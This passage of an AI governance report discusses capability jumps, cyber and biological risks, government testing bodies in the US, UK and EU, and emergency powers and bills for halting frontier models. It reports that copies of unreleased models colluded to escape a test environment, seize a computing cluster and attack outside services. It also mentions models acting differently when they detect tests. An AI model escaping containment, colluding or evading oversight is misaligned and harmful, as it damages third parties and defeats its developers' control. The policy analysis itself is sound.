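| Harm from a model used only by its developer | The developer | Possibly none | Mostly what the developer reports |

Job losses fit the slow-adoption argument well. The journalist Derek Thompson rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusions about safety but agrees that AI will affect employment slowly. They replied to his article *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). According to the reply, Thompson pointed to average economic growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate.

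Some occupations can lose much more work than the average. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in 2025 that a few, such as copywriting and translation, had already lost substantial work. This may be because a customer can replace a freelance translator with a chatbot in an afternoon, without reorganising anything. Even so, a government that responds late can still pay compensation or fund retraining, though these measures can't fully restore every career.

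Cyberattacks depend far less on adoption. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their reply that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They never meant their argument about jobs to cover misuse, where their argument depends on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers.

Attackers can also tolerate unreliable tools. A self-driving car that makes a serious mistake on 1% of trips is unusable, but a criminal who sends 10,000 fraudulent emails and fools 1% of the recipients has 100 victims. So the long effort to make AI dependable, which slows its use in hospitals and cars, does little to delay its use in crime.

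If a developer limits access to its best model, however, as Anthropic did with Mythos, attackers might have to wait for an equivalent. Fist, Khan and colleagues estimate in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that Chinese models and models with published weights trail the frontier by about eight months. With that delay, a regulator that took 24 months to respond would still be about 16 months behind the attackers.

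**AI can cause harm before its developer releases it**, which challenges an assumption in the slow-adoption argument. *AI as Normal Technology* treats risks as arising mainly when people deploy AI, so the speed of development matters little by itself. But according to the Institute for Progress, several copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of a restricted test environment in July 2026. They took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have since reported similar but less complex incidents.

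OpenAI had already been running these models internally. This could reasonably be called deployment, but calling it that doesn't restore the delay, because an AI developer has the hardware, staff and access needed to use a new model as soon as it works.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to try AI on less important work before trusting it with consequential decisions. A system that took instructions too literally would fail those early trials. The trials offer less protection if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that better AI can help detect it. Even if they are right, a developer racing its rivals might give models more responsibility before its engineers have solved the problem.

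Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on slow adoption alone to handle a capability jump. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor, 2025) sets out proposals that people on both sides of the debate can support, including transparency from developers, independent audits and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement. Unlike rules for hospitals or employers, these measures would let officials act before a model reaches the public.

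### Can resilience protect against the faster harms?

Resilience is a hedge because it limits the damage if progress isn't gradual. Stronger email filters, for example, stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer to put defences where attacks arrive because a request to a model for a persuasive email often doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a criminal.

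"AI as Normal Technology" says most of its resilience policies should help whatever happens, including early-warning systems, more technical expertise in government and legal protection for researchers. But it also favours publishing model weights and having several competing regulators, which it acknowledges could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Governments that adopt these two measures are relying more heavily on AI remaining a normal technology, so the paper advises proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course.

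Their best evidence for resilience comes from computer security. For years, programs have searched software for flaws far faster than any person could. Anyone, including criminals, could download many of these tools for free. Yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because a system's owners can examine it more closely than outsiders can. The reply to Thompson argues that society absorbed this change without extraordinary restrictions.

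The same essay acknowledges that the early internet was much less secure. Worms caused billions of dollars in damage, and 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks. They want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing there and for rewards to people who report flaws.

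Slow adoption hurts these defenders. A hospital has to buy a security tool, train staff to use it, and check that each repair won't disable medical equipment. An attacker can try a new model the evening it is released. The delays that protect a hospital's employees from automation therefore leave its computers exposed for longer.

Fist and colleagues propose a three-year national effort to find and repair flaws in widely used free software, and estimate that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months. At that rate, those capabilities would grow nearly 150-fold before the effort ended. Defenders would need to improve by less than that to keep up, because a repaired flaw stays repaired and rewriting old code in a safer programming language can remove whole types of flaw. But the work has to start well before the jump it is meant to protect against.

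Biological attacks are a harder test of resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can intervene at those steps, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Fist and colleagues recommend the same screening but think attackers have a massive advantage. AI can supply much of the information and practical guidance that attackers lack, while defenders also need factories and stockpiles, which AI speeds up less. (They note that, as of mid-2025, studies had not measured a significant benefit to novices.)

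Governments have invested little in resilience. Kapoor and Narayanan blame the number of people who have to cooperate. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to coordinate, and thousands of local organisations have to do the work, whereas a president can restrict one company with a single order. Mengesha (2026) adds in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that the benefits are spread across society but the costs fall on a few organisations, so each has an incentive to spend too little.

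Private money could fill part of the gap. *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". A foundation can pay for security tools and vaccine research, but it can't require DNA suppliers to screen their customers or power companies to repair their software.

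## What technical capacity should governments have in advance?

Governments need people who can find out what a company's newest model does, test it, and explain the results to someone with the power to act, all within a few weeks. No government body could do all of this well in late 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute was the strongest at testing, while the EU's AI Office had the clearest legal right to information. The American centre had little money and no permanent director, although most of the leading companies were in the US.

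Standing technical capacity is the staff, computing power, access and procedures that a government has in place before it needs them. As a hedging action, it helps officials understand a capability jump sooner, so they can limit the damage while the formal rules are being updated. It doesn't make a jump less likely.

### Why governments can't wait for the jump

A legislature can approve emergency funding in days, but hiring experienced staff takes much longer. The EU's AI Office closed applications for its lead scientific adviser in December 2024, and Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported the following year that the post was still empty. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the European Commission had filled it by the end of July 2026, about 19 months after applications closed.

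Staff who work with classified intelligence also need security clearances, which can take many months. Computers that can safely hold a company's most valuable model need protected buildings. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged US centre with its own high-security computing and estimates that setting it up would cost $155 million to $275 million, excluding running costs.

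Access is also slow, because a company and a government have to agree on which models testers may use, what they may record and who may read the results. Even METR needed an invitation from Anthropic to study the company.

Some of these delays come one after another. Suppose an agency takes six months to hire a tester, eight to clear them and three to train them on its systems. If it starts on the day of a jump, the tester is ready 17 months later. If capability doubles every four months, it has grown another 19-fold by then.

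The US government improvised its response to Claude Mythos in April 2026. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), the White House hastily formed a task force of several agencies in the days after the release. Weeks later, the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, still could not use the model. IFP points out that officials had more than a year's warning that AI was approaching this level of capability.

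### Five jobs for a government team

"Technical capacity" can mean almost anything, so it helps to separate the work into five functions:

1. seeing what happens inside AI companies, including with models they haven't released
2. testing those models
3. interpreting the results
4. advising the people who make decisions
5. supporting the response, for example by helping hospitals repair their software

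A government that can't see inside companies will start everything else late, because its testers can only test a model they know about.

Testing takes more than running a benchmark. According to IFP, testers have to try a model with different tools to find its best performance. They may also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by brute force, or failed because the question was faulty.

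Testing can also be expensive. In July, the UK institute warned that a model's apparent cyber abilities depend on how much computing power testers use, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Suppose a model succeeds at a break-in on one attempt in 20, and the attempts are independent. A tester who can afford ten attempts has a 60% chance of seeing no success, while one who can afford 100 will almost certainly see at least one.

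Interpreting test results is a separate skill from running the tests. If a model completes seven of ten practice break-ins, somebody must judge whether the practice networks resemble real ones, what each attempt costs, and how soon criminals could have a comparable model. The argument over whether Mythos was unusually good at finding flaws was about interpretation, and running the same tests again would not have settled it.

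Advice has to reach someone who can act on it in time, and it has to include the uncertainty. A minister who hears only that a model is "dangerous" can't tell whether to call the banks or wait a week for better evidence.

Supporting incident response is the least developed function. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for adding AI to the government's existing incident response plans. Ten months later, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US standards agency, was still "sketching the problem space".

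### The American centre has a new name and an old budget

The US government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It remains part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce.

According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It also assesses foreign models and looks for hidden weaknesses in them. Its remit includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which is awkward because it also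 has to judge American companies' products.

The centre can test some models before release. By June 2026 it had added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier partnerships, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. These agreements give it access to models with the companies' consent.

The US AI safety center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. IFP's figure for the 2026 financial year is about $15 million because it includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027, but prepared that figure before Mythos.

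The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April its new director lost the job within days. A replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Under its new name, the centre has still issued practices for handling incidents while companies train and test models, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people do harmful tasks. This guidance is useful to other testers, but it doesn't include public assessments of particular models.

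The centre is also moving closer to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would move there and work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

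CAISSI may now have a better route for its advice than it had in the spring, but its resources for producing that advice have hardly grown. Congress could make the centre more secure. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

### Britain has the testers, and Brussels has the legal powers

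The UK's AI Security Institute receives £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff. It has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of government computing, and it tests leading models before release. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute, nearly twice its current annual funding.

The AI Security Institute publishes much of what it finds. On one day in October, it released a study of whether removing dangerous data from training makes biological models safer, and another of whether AI agents can rebuild biological tools from a published description. The first found that removing the data worked, but that further training by someone else might undo the effect. This finding is directly useful to a government deciding whether to rely on the method.

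Its advice can also reach decision-makers directly. The institute's vice-chair became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce in September (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). At the end of November, the institute's directors addressed a public letter to the Prime Minister (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

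The institute has two weaknesses. It learns what is happening inside companies by collaborating with them, so a company that wanted to hide something could probably do so. It is also a research organisation, so other bodies have to protect hospitals and power grids. The Treasury's October package includes £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, which should help those bodies.

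The EU's AI Office is a regulator. Since August 2026, companies have had to answer its requests for information and, where necessary, give it access to their models, according to a reply from Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen, reported by Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. In the US, companies can decline such requests.

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research and development before they reach the market. A developer must still notify the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, but the AI Office's right to inspect a model that never leaves the company is less clear than its right to inspect one on the market.

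The Office has more than 140 staff, but most do not examine frontier models. Virkkunen counted over 40 people in the safety unit, mostly with technical backgrounds. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit had 71 people combined in the summer, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027.

That would bring the two units to about 111 people. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030 and found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate.

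The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June for two-year terms (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can alert the Office to systemic risks and advise on how to test models. It could be very helpful for interpretation, since few governments could employ 60 such people full-time. But it first met only this summer, and nobody yet knows how quickly it can answer an urgent question.

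| | US centre (CAISSI) | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Small, with an acting director | Over 100 technical staff | Over 140, with 71 in the two most relevant units |
| Money | $10 million a year | £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October | Inadequate, according to Pour Demain |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements | Collaboration with companies | Legal powers, less clear for models that stay inside a company |
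| Recent published work | Tests of Chinese models, guidance for testers | Research on biological and cyber risks | Mostly codes and legal guidance |
| Weakest functions | Seeing inside companies, supporting a response | Seeing inside an unwilling company, supporting a response | Testing and interpreting at speed |

A single body that combined the three bodies' strengths, with a British team, European legal powers and an office in San Francisco, would come close to what is needed. But each government has to answer to its own voters and protect its own secrets, so governments can share test results much more easily than they can share the right to demand them.

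### What would $84 million buy?

In August 2026 IFP recommended that Congress give the US centre at least $84 million a year. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has suggested $50 million to $100 million.

Most of IFP's figure is staff costs. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone, which gives about $351,000 a person. The 184 staff it wants would cost $64.7 million. Overheads add 10%, bringing the total to $71.1 million. Outside contracts add 10% of that total and computing adds 8%, for a final figure of $83.9 million.

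The computing share is only $5.7 million, and it could run out before the rest of the budget if the UK institute is right that the most informative tests may be expensive. The Federation of American Scientists allows for much more, with running costs of $67 million to $155 million on top of the set-up cost.

IFP also priced a smaller centre at $26 million, close to what the administration has requested for 2027. This centre could run basic tests for the most serious risks, but it would have little time to work with companies and other countries, and could not add AI-specific incident response to industry standards. It would leave the government nearly as badly prepared to respond as it is now.

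IFP thinks the centre's independence and way of working matter more than its size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or cabinet, and to be able to hire outside testers and sign contracts with AI companies for safety and security work.

It also recommends that the White House settle which agency does what. Commerce would lead on frontier AI, and its centre would supply tests and analysis to the other agencies. The National Security Agency would help companies protect their networks, for example, while the Treasury would handle risks to banks. This might have spared officials some days of working out who was in charge during the Mythos episode. By the autumn, though, the administration was drawing the centre's staff towards the White House, which makes Commerce's role less clear.

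The testing centres could not detect a sudden advance in Chinese AI, even with evaluators at every American company. IFP therefore wants the National Security Agency, the CIA and the FBI to put more effort into tracking Chinese AI developers, through a joint organisation whose analysts share the same raw intelligence. The analysts would warn senior leaders if Chinese development posed an imminent risk.

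This would probably take longer to build than the testing centre. Spies are also better at discovering that a company has bought chips or hired a research team than at measuring what its model can do. IFP suggests hiring private AI specialists to help analysts interpret what the spies collect.

### Evaluators with a desk at the company

IFP's most valuable proposal may be to place the centre's staff inside frontier companies. An evaluator who sits in on research meetings would hear about a surprising model in its first days, long before the company wrote a report for the government.

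IFP lists seven leading US developers. Placing three evaluators at each would require 21 people and cost about $7.4 million a year under IFP's assumptions. That is much less than the $84 million plan, but nearly three-quarters of CAISI's current funding.

A team of three can't watch everything. METR's team at Anthropic was about that size and was still unsure how much the company's research had sped up. Resident evaluators would be better at noticing a change and calling for help than at measuring it themselves.

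Inspectors might also grow too friendly with the people they watch. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps resident inspectors at nuclear power plants, limits how long each can stay at one site. An AI agency could do the same, though each rotation would remove an inspector who knew the company's systems.

A centre also needs more people in a crisis than it can keep busy in normal times. IFP mentions that agencies can lend each other staff, and that universities and other outside organisations can temporarily lend people to the government. It considers these loans stopgaps, which they are if officials only start arranging them during the crisis. They would be more useful if, before a crisis, the government chose the people, settled their conflicts of interest and kept their clearances current.

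Exercises would show whether this capacity works. Once a year, officials could give their testers an unfamiliar model, unannounced, and measure how long it took for a correct warning to reach a minister. They might find that the computers are ready but nobody can approve the data transfer at a weekend. Similarly, IFP expects that when planning for rapid progress, the government and companies would gain most from working through the "day after" together, even if they never follow the resulting plan exactly.

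### Disease detectives between epidemics

Public health agencies have faced the same problem for decades. The US Epidemic Intelligence Service, part of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, trains doctors and scientists for two years and sends them to investigate outbreaks at short notice. Alexander Langmuir founded it in 1951, during the Korean War, when American officials feared a biological attack.

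The attack never came, but the officers investigated ordinary outbreaks, which was useful in itself and gave them practice. In 1955, soon after the US began using a new polio vaccine, some vaccinated children developed the disease. Langmuir's officers helped to show that most of the cases involved vaccine from one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories. The government could then resume vaccinating children with other companies' vaccine after a short pause. It would have been hard to recruit and train those officers in the weeks after the first cases.

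The cost between crises is mainly the salaries of several dozen recruits a year and their trainers. An AI version with 60 members would cost about $21 million a year at IFP's figure per person. If each member served two years, 30 would leave every year, and after five years of departures the government could call back 150 former members.

AI testing skills may go out of date faster than outbreak investigation skills, which weakens the comparison. An officer trained on one outbreak can use the same methods throughout a career, whereas a tester who left government two years ago may never have used the current models. Former testers would need regular refresher work, and those who joined AI companies could not investigate their employers.

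### Thirty days after a jump

Suppose a US company finishes training a model that is 12 months ahead of the earlier trend. Unlike previous models, it can carry out complete attacks on the control systems of power plants and water companies. The company begins using it internally on day 1 and plans to announce it three weeks later, giving access only to selected customers.

| Day | Without standing capacity | With standing capacity |
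|---|---|---|
| 1 | No official knows the model exists | An evaluator at the company sees the early scores and calls the centre |
| 3 | Nothing changes | Cleared testers get access under an existing agreement and begin tests they prepared months ago |
| 13 | Nothing changes | The first results show that the model completes most practice attacks |
| 15 | Nothing changes | A second team confirms the main result, and analysts estimate when attackers could have a similar model |
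| 16 | Nothing changes | The responsible minister gets a briefing and approves confidential warnings to utilities |
| 18 | Nothing changes | Security teams at the largest utilities begin using the model to find their own weaknesses |
| 21 | Officials learn about the model from the company's announcement | The announcement surprises the public but not the government |
| 22 | Officials call an urgent meeting with utility executives | Utilities make their first repairs |
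| 30 | Agencies are still asking for access, and rely on the company's own results | Testers check the repairs, and reserve staff help smaller utilities |

The left-hand column is close to what happened with Mythos, and in some ways more favorable, since the Federal Reserve waited months for access to that model.

The right-hand column assumes that tests take ten days, about as long as METR's usually take. It also assumes that the company shares its model voluntarily, so officials need no new law and no order to the company. If the company refused, or insisted on releasing the model to everyone on day 21, officials would need legal powers to stop it.

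Knowing about the model earlier is valuable because defenders have limited time. If attackers get a comparable model eight months after the company does, defenders who wait three months for access lose more than a third of that time, while those who start on day 18 lose about 7%.

This example favours the case for preparation because the testers already had tests for attacks on industrial systems. If the model had suddenly improved at something nobody had thought to test, such as designing a new kind of malicious software that their practice networks could not run, the first results might have looked normal. The evaluator at the company could still report that the researchers were alarmed, which would be a reason to keep looking.

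False alarms are also possible. A promising early score might come from a fault in the test, and utilities that had received two mistaken warnings might ignore the third. This is a good reason to have a second team repeat the result before anyone calls the utilities, even though it takes two days.

### Can governments afford the people?

AI companies can pay far more than governments. IFP expects to offer senior researchers more than the ordinary federal maximum, as existing rules allow for some scientific posts, but a large pay gap would remain.

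The UK's experience suggests that governments can recruit AI experts even though pay is a serious difficulty. The AI Security Institute's research leaders previously led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The institute offers interesting work, early access to models and a chance to influence policy. The EU's AI Office has recruited slowly, but it has also hired from Google. It hired someone from the UK institute too, which helped the office but did not increase the number of experts working for governments overall.

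Short terms might make the pay easier to accept, since a researcher may give up a large salary for two years but not for twenty. However, a tester who expects to work for a company next year has a reason not to offend it.

### Whom would the experts answer to?

Testers need access to the companies' models and sometimes need their money too. The UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab will get £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in credits to use models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A lab that depends on these credits will find it harder to criticise the companies that provide them, though the credits may well be worth having. IFP's proposal to pay companies for safety work could create a similar conflict, because the centre would be testing the results of projects it had funded.

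Legal access reduces this dependence but doesn't remove it. The EU can demand a document only if it knows or suspects the document exists, and company staff will always understand their systems better than outsiders. Evaluators inside companies and protection for whistleblowers would help the Office know what to ask for.

Political interference is harder to prevent, because advisers need to be close to politicians to give good advice. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might get the US centre to alter or play down its findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being nearer the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money, and both views could easily be right.

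Separating scientists from policy officials, as the American air-quality programme does, could partly protect an AI centre from interference. The centre could brief the White House immediately and still have a director with a fixed term, a budget set in law, and a duty to publish its findings after a set delay unless they would help an attacker. The current centre has none of these protections, and its silence about particular models makes it hard to tell whether anyone has interfered.

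### What if the jump never comes?

Most of the money would still be well spent if AI progress slowed next year. The centre already assesses Chinese models, such as DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2, and helps the government evaluate AI systems it wants to buy. Those tasks would remain, just as the disease detectives still had food poisoning to investigate when there was no biological attack.

As insurance, $84 million a year is also fairly cheap. IFP notes that it is about the price of one F-35 fighter jet. If the chance of a dangerous jump were one in 20 each year, the spending would pay for itself if it prevented about $1.7 billion of damage when the jump came. Computer worms in the early 2000s caused damage on that scale. Nobody knows the probability, or how much damage a prepared government would prevent, but the centre wouldn't have to be very effective to justify its cost.

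A government is more likely to spend too little than too much. IFP calls its figure a minimum and says managing a response to automated AI research would probably take far more. A team of fixed size would find it especially hard to keep up if progress kept accelerating. If capability doubles every four months, models improve by about 9% during a two-week test. If it doubles every month, they improve by about 40%, and by the time the testers finish with one model, the company will already be using a much better one.

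## Which emergency powers could governments use?

Governments can already demand information from AI companies, and the EU can ask a developer to withdraw a model from the market. But neither American nor European law explicitly gives governments the power to stop a company from using a dangerous model that it hasn't released. Bills before the US Congress would create that power. The most detailed bill would let an official stop a model on the day of the decision, but only after finding a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. If AI research is accelerating, evidence of that risk might not appear until very late.

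Emergency powers are valuable when progress isn't gradual because they skip most of the response lag. Officials use a power that already exists instead of writing a new rule. How useful each one would be depends on six questions:

1. What sets it off?
2. Who decides?
3. How fast can they act?
4. Does it reach models that only the developer uses?
5. How long does it last?
6. Who reviews it?

### American powers built for other emergencies

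The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defence, which Congress has defined broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. The president doesn't have to declare an emergency first. Officials can require companies to fill government orders first, decide who gets scarce materials and services, and demand information.

In an October 2023 order, President Biden used the information power to make AI developers tell the government about any training run of more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests, whether or not they planned to release the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

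Using the Defense Production Act to stop a model would be much harder to justify legally. A president could try to allocate a company's chips to other work, but Congress passed the act to get things made, and a court might well decide that officials can't use it to halt a product.

Declaring an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 lets a president use emergency powers in other laws, since the act contains none itself. Healy's *Restoring Congressional Oversight over Emergency Powers* cites a count of more than 130, most of which a president can invoke with little more than a signature. These powers are quick to use, but few have much to do with AI. One old law, for example, lets the president close wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. A government lawyer might argue that a computing centre is such a facility, but the power would still require a war or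 threat of war.

Presidents most often declare emergencies to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). It requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or substantially from abroad, and lets the president block transactions and freeze property in which foreigners have an interest. Since January 2025 the Treasury has used it to restrict American investment in Chinese companies that develop advanced AI. The act would be of little use against an American company running its own model on its own chips.

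Courts enforce these limits. The Court of International Trade ruled that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs on nearly all imports, as Reason reported, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act authorises no tariffs. But the tariffs had been in force for about a year by then.

The closest thing to a test of these powers on a frontier model came in June 2026, when the administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Anthropic switched the models off for everyone almost immediately. But the company complied with the order, which covered only who could use the models, so this is weak evidence that officials could stop a company from using a model privately if the company went to court.

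### The EU can ask for a recall

The EU's powers fit AI better because lawmakers wrote them for general-purpose models. Four articles of the AI Act matter in an emergency:

- **Article 90:** the panel of independent experts can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level.
- **Article 91:** the Commission can demand documents and information from the developer.
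- **Article 92:** the Commission can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary.
- **Article 93:** the Commission can request that the developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer that ignores a request up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the request to reduce a systemic risk has to follow an evaluation, so the Commission could in principle ask for a withdrawal immediately. But it would probably first want evidence it could defend in the EU's courts, and collecting that might take weeks or months.

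Article 93 applies to models on the market. The act's introductory text excludes a developer's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product to others and don't affect people's rights. A company would argue that this exclusion covers a model that does its research. The Commission could reply that a model that builds the company's next product is essential to providing that product.

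The Commission has had these powers only since August 2026, so they have almost no record.

### Britain and China

The UK's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows ministers to make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. Such damage includes loss of life and disruption to energy, money or communications. Ministers can act when the emergency is only "about to occur", but the regulations must be urgently needed and existing law must be inadequate.

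Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. Ministers could probably use them to shut down a computing centre in Britain if a model there threatened the power supply, but they couldn't use them to stop the same model running in Texas. The government didn't use these powers even for Covid-19, relying instead on public health law and a new act.

China named AI safety in the national emergency plan that it revised in February 2025. The plan covers emergencies from earthquakes to cyberattacks and sorts them into four levels, with the central government leading the response to the most serious. It mentions AI only briefly and sets no AI capability level at which officials must act. Separate rules from 2023 let regulators suspend a generative AI service, but exempt developers who haven't offered theirs to the public in China. Chinese officials can pressure a company without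 a published rule, so this exemption probably limits them less than a similar one would limit the Commission.

| | Defense Production Act | IEEPA | EU AI Act | UK Civil Contingencies Act | China's emergency plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | Needs of national defence | Unusual threat from abroad | Risk or breach involving a general-purpose model | Threat of serious damage | AI safety incident, loosely described |
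| Who decides | President and agencies | President | Commission | Ministers | Central or local government, by severity |
| How fast | Days | Same day | Probably weeks or months | Same day | Probably hours or days |
| Internal models | Yes for information, doubtful for a halt | Only where foreigners have an interest | Doubtful | Yes, in the UK | Probably |
| How long | Until Congress lets the powers lapse | One year, renewable by the president | No fixed limit | 30 days, renewable | No fixed limit |
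| Who reviews | Courts, to a limited extent | Courts, and Congress subject to a veto | EU courts | Parliament within seven days, and courts | Mostly higher officials |
| Record on AI | Reporting duty, 2023 to 2025 | Limits on investment in China | Powers began in August 2026 | None | Named AI in 2025 |

### The FRONTIER Act would put one official in charge

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a company's development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the bill in July 2026.

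The July text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

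The largest developers would have to hire licensed auditors. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, before completing a technical assessment. The order would bind the developer as soon as it was delivered. Normally the developer would first get a chance to fix the problem, but the Secretary could skip this step if there was no time.

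A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. A final order would need a full written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it, but only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. A developer that broke an order would face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

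The Secretary could also issue narrow orders that forbid one use of a model or allow its use only with certain safeguards, and would have to describe any corrective action that could remove the danger. An order would normally cover modified copies of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a company couldn't avoid the order by slightly retraining the model.

However, the July text covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. If a developer learned to build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, the Secretary would have no authority over it until Congress changed the law. The drafters evidently expected better algorithms to make the threshold too strict, as happened in Europe, rather than too lax.

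Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version keeps a power to block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte has not formally joined it.

### Approval before release, or a judge before a ban

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced models to get approval before releasing one, so officials could keep a model off the market without first proving it dangerous. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), the senator also supports putting independent monitors inside AI companies.

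Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. But *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes the government's current testing as secret and voluntary. If that's right, the bill would change a great deal, because a company could no longer refuse to be tested.

An approval requirement is well suited to a capability jump, because the model stays unreleased while the regulator decides. But the requirement applies only at release, so a company could use the model for its own research while it waited for approval, or without ever applying.

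Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would let a judge decide whether to suspend an AI model. The model would have to pose a risk of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured, or of $1 billion in damage, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Evaluators would have to report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of completing their assessment. The department would then have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and no other federal agency could suspend the model's development, release or internal use.

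*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft bill could make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is today. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

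But the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act in some respects. Hashim credits it with good security rules and with provisions on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. A judge is also a reasonable protection for a company that the government has singled out before. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws and suggested that later proposals would address some of the other problems.

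| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets it off | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Plan to release an advanced model | Risk above the casualty or damage threshold |
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Federal judge, at the department's request |
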